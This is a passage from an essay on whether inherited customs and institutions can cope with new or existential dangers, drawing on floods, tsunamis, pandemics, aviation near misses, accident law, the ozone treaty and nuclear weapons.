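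The objection is sound, but it doesn't make the idea useless. The dead and injured can be counted without agreeing on a remedy, so Ogburn could show that the old law was doing badly, but he could not use the count to establish when a better law was due. A more defensible starting point for the lag is the date when a workable alternative first existed somewhere. Germany introduced accident insurance in 1884, which reduces the American lag to about 26 years. Before 1884, part of the problem was that nobody had shown what to do. This measure gives no starting date for a danger that no country has dealt with successfully.

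### People also change their surroundings

Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown think people exaggerate mismatch. In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis* (2006), they reply to psychologists who hold that modern people live in cities with minds adapted to hunting and gathering. The psychologists' claim is about genes, whereas Ogburn's was about laws, but much of the reply applies to both.

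They mainly argue that living things adapt to their surroundings but also alter them, which biologists call niche construction. Earthworms descend from aquatic animals and still have bodies suited to water, but they survive on land because their tunnelling changes the soil so they can draw moisture from it. People likewise wear clothes, store food and build houses, so a person in a cold country may live at much the same temperature as one in a warm country. An old trait can keep working because people have preserved the conditions it needs.

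People can often solve the problems their inventions create by inventing something else. Crowded towns spread disease, and people eventually built sewers and purified their water. Close reading made short sight a handicap, and spectacles corrected it. When people don't find a solution, their genes may change instead. Yam farmers in West Africa cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred, and a gene that protects against malaria then became more common among them. Laland and Brown calculate that natural selection of typical strength could shift a human trait substantially in about 500 years.

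The wetting method, enriched bread and the Greenland kayak keel are good examples of what Laland and Brown have in mind. But someone has to notice the problem and be able to act on it. They acknowledge that a remedy may go unused because it costs too much or because people don't know what their activities are doing. They also describe the mismatch in early cities as temporary, which is true only on an evolutionary timescale, since cities depended on migrants for much of history.

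They offer the growth of the world's population as overwhelming evidence that most human behaviour still suits its environment. This growth does show that farming and medicine have more than made up for the damage that modern life does to survival. But it is little evidence about any particular practice, since a population can grow quickly while one of its customs does serious harm. The population of the Congo has multiplied since the 1950s, and over the same period konzo began to occur every year in the six villages.

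### Signs of mismatch

A harmful custom may never have worked, so harm alone doesn't show mismatch. Irons cites the Gebusi of New Guinea, who came close to extinction because they killed supposed witches. Irons, Richerson and Boyd all regard low birth rates in rich countries as biologically maladaptive, but Richerson and Boyd blame the spread of harmful culture, while Irons finds it plausible that evolved desires are misfiring in a new environment. To show mismatch, we need some evidence that the practice once fit its environment, plus one or more of the following signs.

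The easiest sign to check is whether people imported the practice. If they did, we can ask what its original users do alongside it, including steps that seem pointless or a matter of taste. Mexican cooks, for example, could have shown any visitor that they prepared maize in lime water. We can ask the same question when a country copies another's constitution or a company copies a rival's safety rules, because the document is easier to copy than the habits that make it work.

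A second sign is that the practice's original benefit or drawback has vanished. Laland and Brown think the craving for sugar, salt and fat was useful when these were scarce. Now that they are cheap, the same craving leads to disease. Comparing places that need a benefit with places that don't helps show whether it has gone. Henrich, in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, describes farmers in Borneo who choose their rice plots by watching birds. He thinks this protects them by making their choices random, so that they don't all plant where last year's harvest was good. The custom is absent or weak among groups that irrigate their rice, for whom the choice of plot matters less. If the farmers who watch birds began irrigating, their custom would probably lose most of its value, though it might survive for generations.

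Mismatch is hardest to detect when the harm is slow or has many possible causes. Even konzo, which cripples people within days, misled observers. Doctors in Mozambique at first suspected a virus, health workers in the Congo mistook some cases for polio, and some Congolese saw it as punishment for misusing a magic charm. A practice that lowers children's IQ by a few points could continue indefinitely unless someone tested them. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a practice is safe, and it is better to look for a sign that appears sooner than illness in people. Flour can be tested for cyanide the same day, and the Tukanoan woman with the chickens also had a quick test.

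## Ask how often the danger returns and who survives it

People who live beside a river or a volcano have no such quick test, and may wait a century or more to find out whether their precautions work. Somebody has to survive a flood or an eruption to learn from it, and the lesson has to last until the next one.

### Dangers that keep coming back

If populations learn from repetition, those that often ran into trouble should have become better at coping with it. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for this pattern in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, spanning 30,000 years. They used radiocarbon dates to estimate population size. Larger populations burn more wood and leave more rubbish, so a period with many dated remains probably had more people.

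The team added up the dates from each region to make a curve, fitted a model of steady growth to it, and recorded a downturn wherever the curve fell clearly below the model. They found 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. They then gave each downturn two scores. If *b* is the height of the curve at the start, *x* its lowest point and *e* its height at the end,

resistance = 1 − 2|*b* − *x*| ÷ (|*b*| + |*b* − *x*|)

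resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| ÷ (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

For example, a population that falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90 by the end scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. The best possible score on both is 1.

Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more downturns than people with several other ways of life, but seem to have become hardier as a result. Riris and colleagues suggest that people learned from each crisis and passed the lessons on. They present this as speculation, since radiocarbon dates can't show what people knew.

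The frequency measure may have produced part of the result. It divides the number of downturns a region has had so far by the length of the current one. A region's tenth downturn therefore counts as 200 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years and as 20 if it lasts 500, however long ago the ninth one was. This makes short downturns look frequent, and short downturns also have less time to become deep.

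Heaton, Al-assam and Bard argue in *A new approach to radiocarbon summarisation* (2025) that curves made by adding up radiocarbon dates are not statistically valid. When they simulated 50 remains from a single period of 50 years, the curve had a false peak about 200 years too early. They conclude that nobody can reliably interpret a particular dip below a growth model, and Riris and colleagues used such dips to identify downturns. They criticise the method in general, and Riris and colleagues expected such errors to add noise without biasing the results. But false dips would probably be short and shallow, so they too would look like frequent trouble that people withstood well.

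The study also excluded regions with no downturns, so it provides no evidence of how populations without a history of downturns would have coped. Its finding fits the theory that people learn from repeated dangers, but is weak evidence for that theory. Even if the theory is right, the learning was slow. The historian John Haldon, who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times (2024) that a pattern on this timescale is "not going to help us at present".

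### The floods that settlers forgot

When a danger comes about once a century, people may have time to forget what they learned. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied how long the memory of great floods affected where people in the Czech lands chose to live. They measured how high the centres of 1,293 towns and villages stood above the nearest river or stream. These settlements were founded in the decades before and after seven extreme floods on the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845.

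In the 25 years after a flood, people founded settlements higher above the water than in the 25 years before it. In the next 25 years they founded them at roughly the old height again, with no clear further change in the 50 years after that. The floods were between 61 and 224 years apart, so people had always lost this caution before the next flood.

Fanta and colleagues think the lesson lasted only as long as there were living witnesses. They even call the idea that people hand down knowledge of distant events a "myth". But as they acknowledge, the settlers may have remembered the floods and decided to live near the water anyway. A family needed water every day, while great floods came on average 121 years apart.

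Two other results make the study harder to interpret. Settlers outside the Vltava basin, the intended comparison group, reacted even more strongly, probably because many of the floods struck much of central Europe. That leaves no unflooded region to compare against. Within the basin, the settlements founded after each flood stood progressively higher over the centuries. This could mean that people remembered floods for longer, or just that later settlers moved into the hills.

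### The wave that Simeulue remembered

The Indonesian island of Simeulue, off the coast of Sumatra, is a famous counterexample. In 1907 an earthquake and tsunami killed many of its people. The survivors told their children about the *smong*, the local word for such a wave, and later generations passed the story on in tales, songs and lullabies. Its lesson was to run to the hills after a strong earthquake, especially if the sea drew back.

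On 26 December 2004, one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck close to Simeulue. Waves more than 10 metres high reached the island's northern end less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped, too soon for any official warning. The tsunami killed well over 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, but only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 inhabitants are reported to have died.

The geologist Brian McAdoo and his colleagues interviewed survivors, all of whom knew about 1907 and what to do. Far more people died in the mainland village of Jantang. The island also had the advantage of hills close to the shore and waves that averaged only about 3 metres in the more populous south. But those waves still destroyed whole villages, so escaping quickly probably did save most of the islanders.

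The lesson had lasted 97 years, by which time hardly anyone who could remember 1907 was still alive. The Czech settlers seem to have stopped acting on theirs after about 25 years. The difference may be partly due to what each lesson required. Running up a hill takes an hour or so, even if the alarm is false, but living well above a river means carrying water every day to avoid a flood that most people will never see.

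Earthquakes also reminded the islanders of the danger. Great tsunamis are rare there, but earthquakes are common, and each one gave parents a reason to tell the *smong* story again. People living by a river get no such reminder on an ordinary day. The islanders also learned from the story exactly what to do and when. The Czech settlers probably knew that higher ground was safer, but according to Fanta and colleagues, they didn't know precisely where the flood zone ended.

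Physical reminders may also help people remember floods. *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343* identifies 16 floods in those two years. Only the Magdalena Flood stayed in public memory, perhaps because people in German towns put up flood marks and plaques on prominent buildings. However, people can remember a flood and still build beside the river. Fanta and colleagues found no sign that chroniclers' accounts of floods changed where ordinary people settled.

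Simeulue shows that people can learn a lasting lesson from a single disaster, but not how often they do. We hear about the island because its story worked. If people on other coasts had similar stories and forgot them, we wouldn't know. So for any inherited rule that protects against a rare danger, it is worth asking what people give up to follow it and what reminds them of it in the years when nothing happens.

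### When one disaster is enough

On Simeulue, people survived and taught their children. A severe disaster can also make a rule more common without anyone learning from it or changing their mind. Suppose 10 of 100 separate villages keep a rule that fully protects them, and a disaster destroys the other 90. Every remaining village now has the rule. At the extinction rates among New Guinea clans, an equally protective rule would have needed about 24 generations to spread from 10% to 90% of groups.

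Milder disasters need to be repeated. If each one destroys a share *d* of the villages without the rule, and no new villages appear, the ratio of protected to unprotected villages grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) each time. As with the clans, it has to grow 81-fold:

| Share of unprotected villages lost each time | Disasters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 42 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Severity can therefore replace repetition, provided that some groups have the rule beforehand and the disaster spares them.

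One such episode can also be good evidence that the rule works. If the rule had no effect and ten villages survived at random, the chance of their being exactly the ten with the rule would be about one in 17 trillion. But this assumes that each village's survival was independent of the others'. If all ten stood in the same sheltered valley, the valley, rather than the rule, may have saved them. Their other customs will also have become universal, including any harmful ones.

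Real disasters often spare people because of where they live. About 7,300 years ago, one of the largest eruptions since the last ice age devastated southern Japan. Crema, Kuwahata and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan*, found that the population collapsed in the regions next to the volcano, while some other nearby populations grew. One local pottery style continues above the ash layer, even in southern Kyushu, which suggests that some local people survived.

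Selection probably could not have shaped any inherited rule for this eruption, because the volcano's previous eruption on that scale happened about 95,000 years ago. Distance from the volcano and the quick recovery of coastal food supplies may largely explain who survived. The survivors kept their customs, but their survival is little evidence that the customs protected them.

### One world instead of a hundred villages

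Now suppose that the hundred villages have merged into a single community with one set of rules. Selection among communities can no longer favor the protective rule, because there are no longer communities with different rules. If the merged community has the rule, it survives, but there are no ruined villages to show that the rule mattered. If it lacks the rule, nobody is left to adopt it.

The merger also makes it less likely that at least one community has the rule. If each independent community has a one in ten chance of having it, the chance that at least one does is 99.997 per cent with 100 communities, 41 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. This is a further reason to worry about the falling number of independent cultures.

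But keeping communities separate helps only if a disaster in one doesn't spread to the others. Suppose a careless laboratory in any village could release a virus that would kill everyone. If each of the 100 villages has a 99 per cent chance of being careful enough, the chance that they all are is only 37 per cent. Adding more independent communities then increases the danger, and selection can't favour the careful ones because they die along with the careless ones.

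Nick Bostrom calls dangers on this scale existential risks, meaning that they threaten human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, states the objection to inherited institutions: "We have not evolved mechanisms, either biologically or culturally, for managing such risks." He argues that our instincts and customs come from long experience with wild animals, hostile tribes, poisonous food, earthquakes and epidemics. These are terrible for their victims, but none has ever threatened the future of humanity as a whole.

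He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very large asteroid or comet. He counts the first atomic test in 1945 as the first man-made one, because some people feared it might set fire to the atmosphere. Such a fire turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody could have safely learned that by trial and error.

Bostrom concludes that people have to anticipate existential risks and act before anything goes wrong, because there will be no chance to learn from the mistake. He also concludes that they "cannot necessarily rely" on institutions, moral norms and security policies that developed in response to other dangers. He accepts that these might work against existential risks, but denies that their past success is a good reason to trust them here.

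Bostrom later developed the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he accepts that humanity's long survival is some reassurance about natural dangers, but points out that we have no record of surviving the new ones we are creating. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks we have avoided one more through luck than good judgment, and we have no way to un-invent a technology.

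Existential risks also include disasters that leave people alive. For example, Bostrom describes a repressive world government that uses advanced surveillance to make itself permanent. Its subjects might know which mistake had led to it and still be unable to correct it. So we should ask who would survive a failure and whether they would be free to change the rule.

### What survivors can infer from having survived

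In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) warn against inferring safety from past survival. Nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so the record that survivors see may leave out the worst cases. This bias is called an observation selection effect. It applies to the argument, which a defender of inherited institutions might make, that people have predicted disaster many times and we have survived.

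They illustrate it with a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that intelligent life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 would still have inhabitants afterwards. So 550 planets would have someone to study the past, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, would have an eruption on record. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

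If such eruptions always killed everyone, no survivor would find one in the record, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history of how likely such events are. Bostrom had already drawn this lesson in 2002, writing that our past success may provide "no ground for expecting success in the future".

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake. Survivors are likely to find fewer disasters in their past than the real risk would suggest, but their long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, because most planets where life lasts a long time are safe ones. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency of disasters is a good guide to the true frequency, provided the record is long enough.

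He imagines a Martian who watches Earth and would survive even if everyone on it died. If she saw life on Earth continue for a very long time, she could reasonably conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, and it is no weaker for the fact that they couldn't have observed their own extinction.

Thomas seems to have the stronger argument. A man who has survived a thousand rounds of Russian roulette has learned something about whether the gun is loaded, even though he could have learned that it was loaded only by dying. We can learn a lot about a risk from surviving for a long time. Thomas reports an estimate that humanity's 200,000 years of survival are a million times stronger evidence for a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 100 million than for one of 7 in 100,000.

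But this supports the case for inherited institutions less than it might appear to, because the 200,000-year record is evidence about natural dangers. Thomas himself notes that there is little to go on when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter, because the United States and its rivals have both had them only since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been about 0.03 per cent, so we can more or less rule that rate out. If it had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been 46 per cent, so peace until now is quite compatible with that rate. At 1 per cent a year, a nuclear war within the next hundred years is more likely than not.

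Survival alone also can't show why we survived, because a naturally safe world will survive under good institutions or bad ones. People who can observe only one world may be able to conclude that they have been fairly safe, but not that their institutions made them so.

### Do catastrophes have smaller relatives?

Bostrom's argument is most convincing if existential risks have nothing in common with anything people have survived. He acknowledges in a footnote that some resemble past events. Small meteors hit Earth far more often than large ones, and scientists can use them to estimate how likely a large one is. But he adds that for most serious existential risks "there is no precedent".

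People may be able to prepare for a catastrophe by practising on smaller events of the same kind. Near misses and AI incidents could serve the same purpose. But the small event has to resemble the large one in the ways that matter for the response. A family that has always escaped floods by going upstairs has learned a habit that works in small floods but can kill them in a large one. We can estimate how often to expect a large meteor by counting meteors, but the counting gives nobody practice at stopping one.

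Adapting to small dangers can even make the large one worse. Riris and colleagues mention the Norse settlers of Greenland, who came to depend on a narrow diet from the sea. The diet protected them when crops failed, their most common danger, but left them more vulnerable when the climate cooled over a longer period. Someone who judged the diet by how often it got them through bad years would have grown more confident in it as it became more dangerous.

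The other weak point is the word "unprecedented", because whether it applies depends on how broadly we describe a danger. Bostrom's list of familiar dangers includes AIDS and the Chernobyl accident, although doctors had never seen AIDS before the 1980s and no earlier reactor accident had been as severe. A defender of old institutions could just as easily count an engineered virus as one more epidemic.

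As with the Yasawan taboos, the answer depends on what makes the old rule work. Quarantine works when people can tell who may be infected and isolate them before the disease has spread widely. An engineered virus that made people ill within a day would be new to medicine, but quarantine might well contain it, so for this purpose it would have many precedents. Bostrom worries about a highly lethal virus that stays hidden for a long time. It could already have spread widely by the time anyone knew whom to isolate, and centuries of successful quarantines would be no evidence that the next one would work.

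## Test what might stand in for trials

Quarantine is a ready-made answer to one kind of problem, but people have also inherited ways of finding new answers. A defender of old institutions can argue that these methods work on surprises of any kind, that people can learn from failures much smaller than the one they fear, and that governments have already coped with new global dangers.

### Tools for finding answers

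In Hayek's example, a walker carries a pocket knife for the kinds of situations that usually come up on walks. In a 1968 lecture he went further and argued that competition is worth having only because nobody can predict its results. If people already knew the best method, they wouldn't need competition to find it.

Several old institutions work even on problems that nobody foresaw. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, whether or not they know that a mine has closed. A court can hear a complaint about a machine that did not exist when the court's rules developed. Scientists can test a claim about a new virus, and voters can remove a government for a mistake that no constitution mentions.

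The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called the underlying ability "deutero-learning", or learning to learn. Burton explains in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* that because errors are harmful, people and animals form habits that solve whole classes of problems, so they need fewer trials for each new one. The psychologist Harry Harlow demonstrated this in 1949 by giving monkeys hundreds of puzzles, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. At first the monkeys needed many tries to learn which object to choose, but by the end they were nearly always right on the second try. Their first try was still a guess, so if a wrong guess had been fatal, even the most experienced monkey would have had only a 50% chance of surviving each new puzzle.

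Burton thinks existential risks rule out both kinds of learning, since nobody can learn how to learn from trials that never happen. That seems too strong, because people can apply habits of reasoning they formed on other problems, as Burton expects. But some of those habits may be wrong for existential risks. Courts, markets and voters mostly respond after harm has occurred, which has worked well against dangers that allow a second try.

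*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) makes the most detailed case for inherited tools of reasoning. It argues that people learn from their culture what counts as good evidence, and that some institutions help groups to think. The lowest-ranking members of the Canadian Supreme Court and of the Great Sanhedrin, the assembly of ancient Israel, gave their views before they could hear their seniors. Courts, legislatures and scientific journals have people argue against each other, which helps because we find flaws in other people's arguments more easily than in our own. These practices should help with almost any subject.

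But a reasoning tool also needs feedback to improve. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that dream interpreters helped Chinese emperors make state decisions for more than 2,000 years, and that official reports appeared to confirm the dreams. Good tools can also spread slowly, as the secret ballot did among other democracies after France put it in its constitution in 1795.

The other general tools also have limits. No insurer can sell a policy against human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim on it, so a company can't learn from rising premiums that its product is making extinction more likely. Elections can correct a bad government only if it hasn't already made itself permanent.

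### From mail coaches to cars

Accident law is a good test of the claim that general rules can handle new things, since judges have had to apply it to one new machine after another. In 1842 an English court ruled against a mail-coach driver who was lamed when his coach broke down. The man responsible for keeping the coach in repair had a contract with the Postmaster General but not with the driver, so he owed the driver nothing. Under this rule, people could rarely sue a manufacturer unless they had bought from him directly.

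American judges gradually made exceptions. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue a manufacturer who had labelled the poison belladonna as extract of dandelion, although her husband had bought it from a druggist. Later decisions applied the exception to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In 1910 Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed. Six years later the court held that Buick had owed him a duty of care, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that precedents from "the days of travel by stage coach" did not fit modern conditions.

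The judges extended one principle from poison to cars, and no legislature had to foresee the car. The change came in 1916, 20 years after the first American car sales. Some states took much longer, and Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946.

This is evidence for the generality defence, but it is limited. A collapsing wheel injures people in much the same way as a collapsing coach, and there were many trials, because cars killed about 8,000 Americans in 1916 alone. Lawsuits also fell well short of making cars safe. Annual deaths had passed 50,000 by 1966, when Congress provided for federal safety standards, although Americans were driving far more by then.

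Liability law had trouble dealing with nuclear power even before any American power station had a serious accident. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst reactor accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover per reactor, and manufacturers did not want to build reactors if claims were unlimited. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that could pay for only a small part of the harm, and courts might not survive an existential catastrophe.

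### What COVID-19 tested

Most of the world faced the same new virus within a few months in 2020, which allows a comparison between countries. The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture "tight" if it has strict norms and punishes people who break them, and "loose" if it is more permissive. *Quantitative relationships between national cultures and the increase in cases* describes her earlier survey of nearly 7,000 people in 33 countries, which found tighter cultures in societies that had been under more pressure from natural or man-made disasters. If tightness prepares a society for danger in general, it should help against a danger nobody has faced before.

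In *The relationship between cultural tightness–looseness and COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Gelfand, Jackson and colleagues estimated that by 16 October 2020, before vaccination began, culturally loose nations had 7,132 cases and 183 deaths per million people, while culturally tight nations had 1,428 cases and 21 deaths per million. They adjusted these estimates for under-reporting, climate, demographics and some other differences.

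The result has partly held up. Callaghan (2026), in *Cultural tightness and scientific capacity*, found that Gelfand's measure still predicted fewer cases and deaths across 40 countries. But a rival measure, based on how much survey answers vary within a country, had no significant effect once he added controls. Li, Akaliyski and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible societies excelled in saving lives in the first phase*, compared 37 countries and found that deaths were more strongly linked to "flexibility", a trait that combines self-control with willingness to adapt. Flexibility is most common in East Asia, so it is hard to separate from other things East Asian countries share.

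Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, argue that countries with a common cultural ancestry are not separate pieces of evidence, a criticism that applies to all these studies. They found that countries with shared ancestry tend to be similarly tight. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations about economic development and values, half were compatible with no relationship. Gelfand's result may still be right, but forty or fifty related countries provide much less evidence for it than the same number of independent countries would.

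Experience of SARS, a closely related disease that killed 774 people in 2003, also seems to have mattered. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that in late January 2020 people in places that had recorded SARS deaths searched for "SARS" on Google five times as much as people elsewhere. Governments there also reacted more strongly to rising case numbers. The link between cases and school closures was more than twice as strong as in other countries, and the link with workplace closures was nearly three times as strong. After 11 March, countries without SARS deaths had 59 per cent more cases per head.

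Ru and colleagues excluded mainland China, controlled for trade with it, and found the same pattern outside Asia. But only three countries outside Asia had any SARS deaths, and two of them, France and South Africa, had one each. Experience with SARS also didn't guarantee success against COVID-19. The United States had dealt with SARS and still did badly, according to *Why were some countries more successful than others*. China took about five months to begin a nationwide response to SARS but less than two to impose large-scale measures against COVID-19, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. Even so, *Effective COVID-19 Control* found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore, which had all had SARS, acted much faster at the start.

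If the SARS effect is real, it counts somewhat against the generality defence, because countries did better when they had met this kind of danger before. Even a good general tool for learning protects people only when they act on what they have learned, and Callaghan also found no robust link between a country's scientific output and its cases or deaths before vaccines.

The vaccines are better evidence for the defence. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating people that December. Several of the vaccines came from fairly permissive countries, which fits Callaghan's suggestion that strict norms may help people follow health advice but hinder new ideas. But the designers had a head start from research on related viruses. By the time vaccination began, COVID-19 had killed about 1.5 million people by official counts, even though the vaccines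 were developed quickly by scientific standards and most people survived the disease.

### Learning from accidents that did not happen

South Korea had learned from a much smaller outbreak. In 2015 another coronavirus disease, MERS, infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early February 2020 it approved its first test for COVID-19. People may be able to learn from small failures how to prevent large ones, without suffering a large one first.

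March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn from few past cases. One method is to learn more from each event by recording many details and asking people with different interests to interpret it. The other is to also study near misses and events that people only imagine, as in a simulation. With either method, an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant, but they can agree on the wrong story and have little chance of discovering the mistake from a single event.

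Airlines especially need such methods. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that as accidents become rarer, people who learn mainly from accidents have less to learn from. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood their approach to Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

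In 1976 the US government set up a national system for reporting such incidents. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences. NASA removes their names, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation promptly can usually avoid a penalty. Fear of blame can discourage learning as well as reporting. In flight simulator experiments, novice pilots who had to answer to supervisors were less likely to think about what they could have done differently.

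The formula used for the grain stores shows how much near misses can help. Suppose one landing procedure leads to one crash in 10 million flights and another leads to two. To tell them apart, we would need about 236 million flights under each, or roughly six years of the world's airline traffic. If near misses are a hundred times as common as crashes, we could count those instead and need only 2.4 million flights under each, or about three weeks of traffic. But this works only if the procedure that causes twice as many near misses also causes twice as many crashes.

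Someone also has to act on the reports. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Despite these records, the Federal Aviation Administration had left the helicopter route where it was.

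People can also read a near miss in opposite ways, as March and his co-authors recognised. When two aircraft pass too close, one manager may conclude that the system is dangerous, and another that it is safe because the pilots avoided each other. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* reports that people seldom learn effectively from rare events, largely because they interpret such events to suit what they already believe.

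### Organisations that cannot afford a first error

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations where one serious error could cause a disaster. They looked at air traffic control, a nuclear power station and aircraft carriers. Carrier crews train constantly, several people check each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop flights if he sees a danger. One seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck, so aircraft already in the air had to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it. The next day his commander praised him in front of the crew.

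The navy had already suffered many disasters, so these organisations don't prove that people can avoid disaster without first suffering one. In 1954 alone, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and 535 lives in flying accidents. Later crews inherited procedures worked out after such losses and practised them daily in conditions that changed little. Their record is good evidence that an organisation can stop making errors it understands, but it doesn't show whether the same organisation could get something right the first time.

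### Wildavsky's case for making mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought people were too eager to prevent every error. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he denied that the accident refuted him. He developed the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which argues that resilience, the ability to recover from errors and learn from them, is usually a better strategy than trying to prevent harm in advance.

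His target was the principle of "trial without error", which forbids a new technology until its makers can show that it will do no harm. Since we often find out what is harmful only by trying things, this principle also stops us from learning. It also ignores the harm that a new technology might prevent. For example, in 1955 faulty batches of polio vaccine from one laboratory paralysed some 200 people and killed ten. The government suspended vaccination, tightened its checks and resumed. By 1962 the United States had fewer than 1,000 cases of polio a year, down from nearly 58,000 in 1952. A rule against any error would have kept the vaccine off the market, and far more children would have been paralysed.

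Three Mile Island supports Wildavsky better than his critics allowed. The accident ruined a reactor but released little radiation, and the industry responded by founding an institute that inspects plants and shares reports of mistakes among them. The industry had badly needed such sharing before the accident. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, and operators there had also mistakenly cut off the cooling water. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power and came to little harm, but nobody had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island heard about the incident.

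Wildavsky allowed exceptions. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accept that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky recommends anticipation where people can predict a danger and know what to do about it, and resilience where they cannot.

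These two exceptions conflict when a danger is both unpredictable and impossible to recover from. People can't anticipate it in detail, and they can't risk learning about it by experience. Wildavsky's advice for uncertain conditions was to build up general resources, such as wealth and knowledge, that help with whatever happens. That makes sense if people survive to use them. For dangers that would leave no survivors, his own argument suggests running trials small enough to recover from, which works only if those trials reveal the larger danger. AI companies use the same reasoning to justify releasing their systems gradually.

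### The ozone treaty and the bomb

The most direct answer to the objection is that people have already survived new global dangers. The two best-known are nuclear weapons and damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Several governments restricted spray cans within a few years. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed on a global rule, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987, 13 years after the first warning.

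The rule was largely designed deliberately. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, required regular scientific reviews, and let its members speed up the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. The first version called for industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

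The ozone agreement was a success for foresight, since governments acted before most of the expected harm to health had occurred. It was also a success for inherited institutions, because scientific research revealed the problem, diplomacy produced the agreement, and chemical companies competed to sell substitutes. Those companies had a reason to cooperate once they expected strict rules everywhere. The designers did not need to get the first version of the agreement right, because the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for them to revise it.

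Luck helped too. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have used bromine compounds instead of chlorine compounds. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, and he thought the world might then have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons in the 1970s, before scientists understood the chemistry.

Rules for nuclear weapons formed more slowly. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The first treaty limiting tests came 18 years after Hiroshima, in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war. The first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles followed in 1972.

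Governments designed the treaties, the hotline between Washington and Moscow, and the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. But the most important rule, that nobody uses nuclear weapons in war, emerged without a treaty. American presidents declined to use them in Korea and Vietnam, and each refusal strengthened the expectation of another. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls this the nuclear taboo. It is a defender's best example of a rule that evolved to meet a new danger. However, it developed alongside the threat of retaliation, and we can't tell how well it would work without that threat.

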